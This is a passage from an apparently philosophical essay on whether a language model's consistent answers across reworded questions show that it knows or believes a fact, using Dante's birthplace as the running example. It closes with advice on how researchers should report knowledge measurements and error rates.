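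Psychologists also allow for knowledge that people can't immediately recall. In research on the "feeling of knowing", people who have failed to recall an answer say how likely they are to know it, and a second test checks whether they were right. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) list the tests that earlier studies used. Most offered a choice of answers, a few supplied the first letter, and a few asked for the answer again. The second test makes sense only if people can know an answer they failed to recall.

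The comparison with people has limits, because someone who can't recall Dante's birthplace usually says nothing or says they can't remember, while a model often names a different city. Failing to recall a fact is compatible with knowing it. But if a model answers "Florence" to one wording and "Rome" to another with equal confidence, the second answer is harder to explain as a failure of recall.

Suppose a model is asked where Dante was born in 20 equally common wordings, and only one produces "Florence" while the other 19 produce "Rome". A user would get the right answer 5% of the time, and would have no reason to prefer it to "Rome". On Rose and Schaffer's view of belief, the model's main disposition is to answer "Rome", so if it believes anything about Dante's birthplace, it believes something false. A tester who credits it with knowing the truth would have to explain how it can know a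 fact that it gets wrong in nearly every wording.

This is a good reason not to tell users that the model knows the fact, but a weaker reason to say that the model hasn't stored it. If one wording works, a developer might be able to make the fact available under other wordings through further training, whereas a fact that was never stored would need new data. The reply therefore supports requiring agreement for usable knowledge, but leaves open whether stored knowledge requires it.

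### Stable answers as beliefs

Agreement isn't enough for knowledge, because a stable answer can be false. It might still be enough for belief, since beliefs can be false too. On a dispositional view, believing that Dante was born in Rome means tending to speak, act and reason as if he was. A model that answers "Rome" under every wording shows at least part of that pattern. If that is enough for belief, a stable error is a false belief, and agreement measures what the model believes.

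Some researchers already use agreement this way. According to Fierro and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2023) study what models believe instead of what they know, because they think belief is easier to establish. They test whether a model's answers stay consistent when the question is reworded and whether the model accepts what follows from those answers.

The main objection is that a disposition to say one city's name is not enough to count as a belief. Someone who believes that Dante was born in Rome would also deny that he was born in Tuscany, send a tourist looking for his birthplace to Rome, and be surprised by a plaque in Florence. Crispin Sartwell, whose definition of knowledge is the basis for tb-knowledge, argued that no belief exists in isolation. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat robust dispositions to act as necessary for having beliefs and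 desires.

Xu and colleagues' Belfast example gives the objection some support, because the model's answers agreed perfectly with each other but didn't fit its answer about which county Belfast is in.

The objection doesn't rule out beliefs in models, since people also hold isolated beliefs. Someone who learned for a quiz that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso may be unable to find either on a map, but most people would still say she believes it. Models can also show more than a verbal habit. A falsehood that spreads through a model's reasoning, as some did after Slocum and colleagues' training, is much more plausibly a belief than one that appears only as the answer to one question.

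Favourite guesses need different treatment. A model that says every medieval Italian poet came from Florence has a stable disposition, but not one about Dante in particular. If the model believes anything, it is closer to "poets like this come from Florence". Fierro and colleagues' definition also requires high confidence, so under it a stable answer that the model gives a low probability probably wouldn't be a belief.

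Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, considers what causes a model's answers, not just its dispositions to give them. She argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, although Davies himself denied that neural networks could. One of his conditions, causal systematicity, requires roughly that when several responses fit one pattern, the same internal state helps cause all of them. In Dante's case, one stored state would have to help cause the answer "Florence" under each wording. A model that had separately memorised "Dante was born in Florence" and "Dante's birthplace is Florence" would give matching answers without meeting this condition.

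Agreement across rewordings is evidence that the answers have a common cause. The evidence is stronger when the model is unlikely to have memorised each answer separately, such as when a question uses unusual words that no training text resembles. A more direct test would change the model's internal state and see whether the answers to all the rewordings change together. If they changed one at a time, even perfect agreement would come from separate memories that happened to match.

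### What a researcher should report

A researcher can respond to these arguments in three ways. One is to define knowledge as agreement on a right answer across a fixed set of wordings. Anyone with the same wordings can then repeat the measurement without first settling what knowledge is. A paper that uses this definition should publish the wordings, the scoring rule and the threshold, and say that the model "was right under these ten wordings" wherever "knows" could mislead. Yu and colleagues got different all-wordings scores from different sets of rewordings. Under this definition, those scores measure different things, so it makes no sense to ask which is right.

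Defining knowledge as agreement also makes it too easy to create. Elazar and colleagues showed, by training BERT, that a model can learn to give matching answers while becoming less accurate. Requiring the answers to be right would exclude consistent errors, but a model's default guess would still count as knowledge wherever it happened to be right.

Another way is to treat agreement as one condition for knowledge, alongside truth and some protection against luck. The researcher should then report how many facts pass each condition. Suppose that a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly under the original wording and 400 under all ten. For 100 of those 400, it gives the same answer when the tester removes the subject's name from the question. Reporting only that "the model knows 300 facts" would leave out the 200 it got right under the original wording but not under all ten, and the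 100 it got right every time but may have guessed. Anyone who doubts that agreement is necessary for knowledge should describe the 200 as undecided, not as unknown.

The third way is to treat agreement as fallible evidence of knowledge. This fits the cases above best, because it allows for a student who knows more than he thinks, a model that has stored a fact it can't always produce, and a model that makes the same guess however the question is worded. But researchers have to say which claim the evidence is meant to support. The same answers can be much better evidence that a model has stored a fact than that it will answer most users correctly, or the reverse.

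This approach also requires error rates. Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 facts pass, and that separate checks suggest that 85% of known facts pass and 10% of unknown ones do. The formula used earlier with invented subjects then puts the share of known facts at:

$$\frac{0.40-0.10}{0.85-0.10}=0.40$$

The estimate is 400 known facts, the same as the number that passed, but about 60 of the facts that passed would be unknown and about 60 of those that failed would be known. The researcher could report the total with some confidence, but should describe each fact only as probably known or probably unknown.
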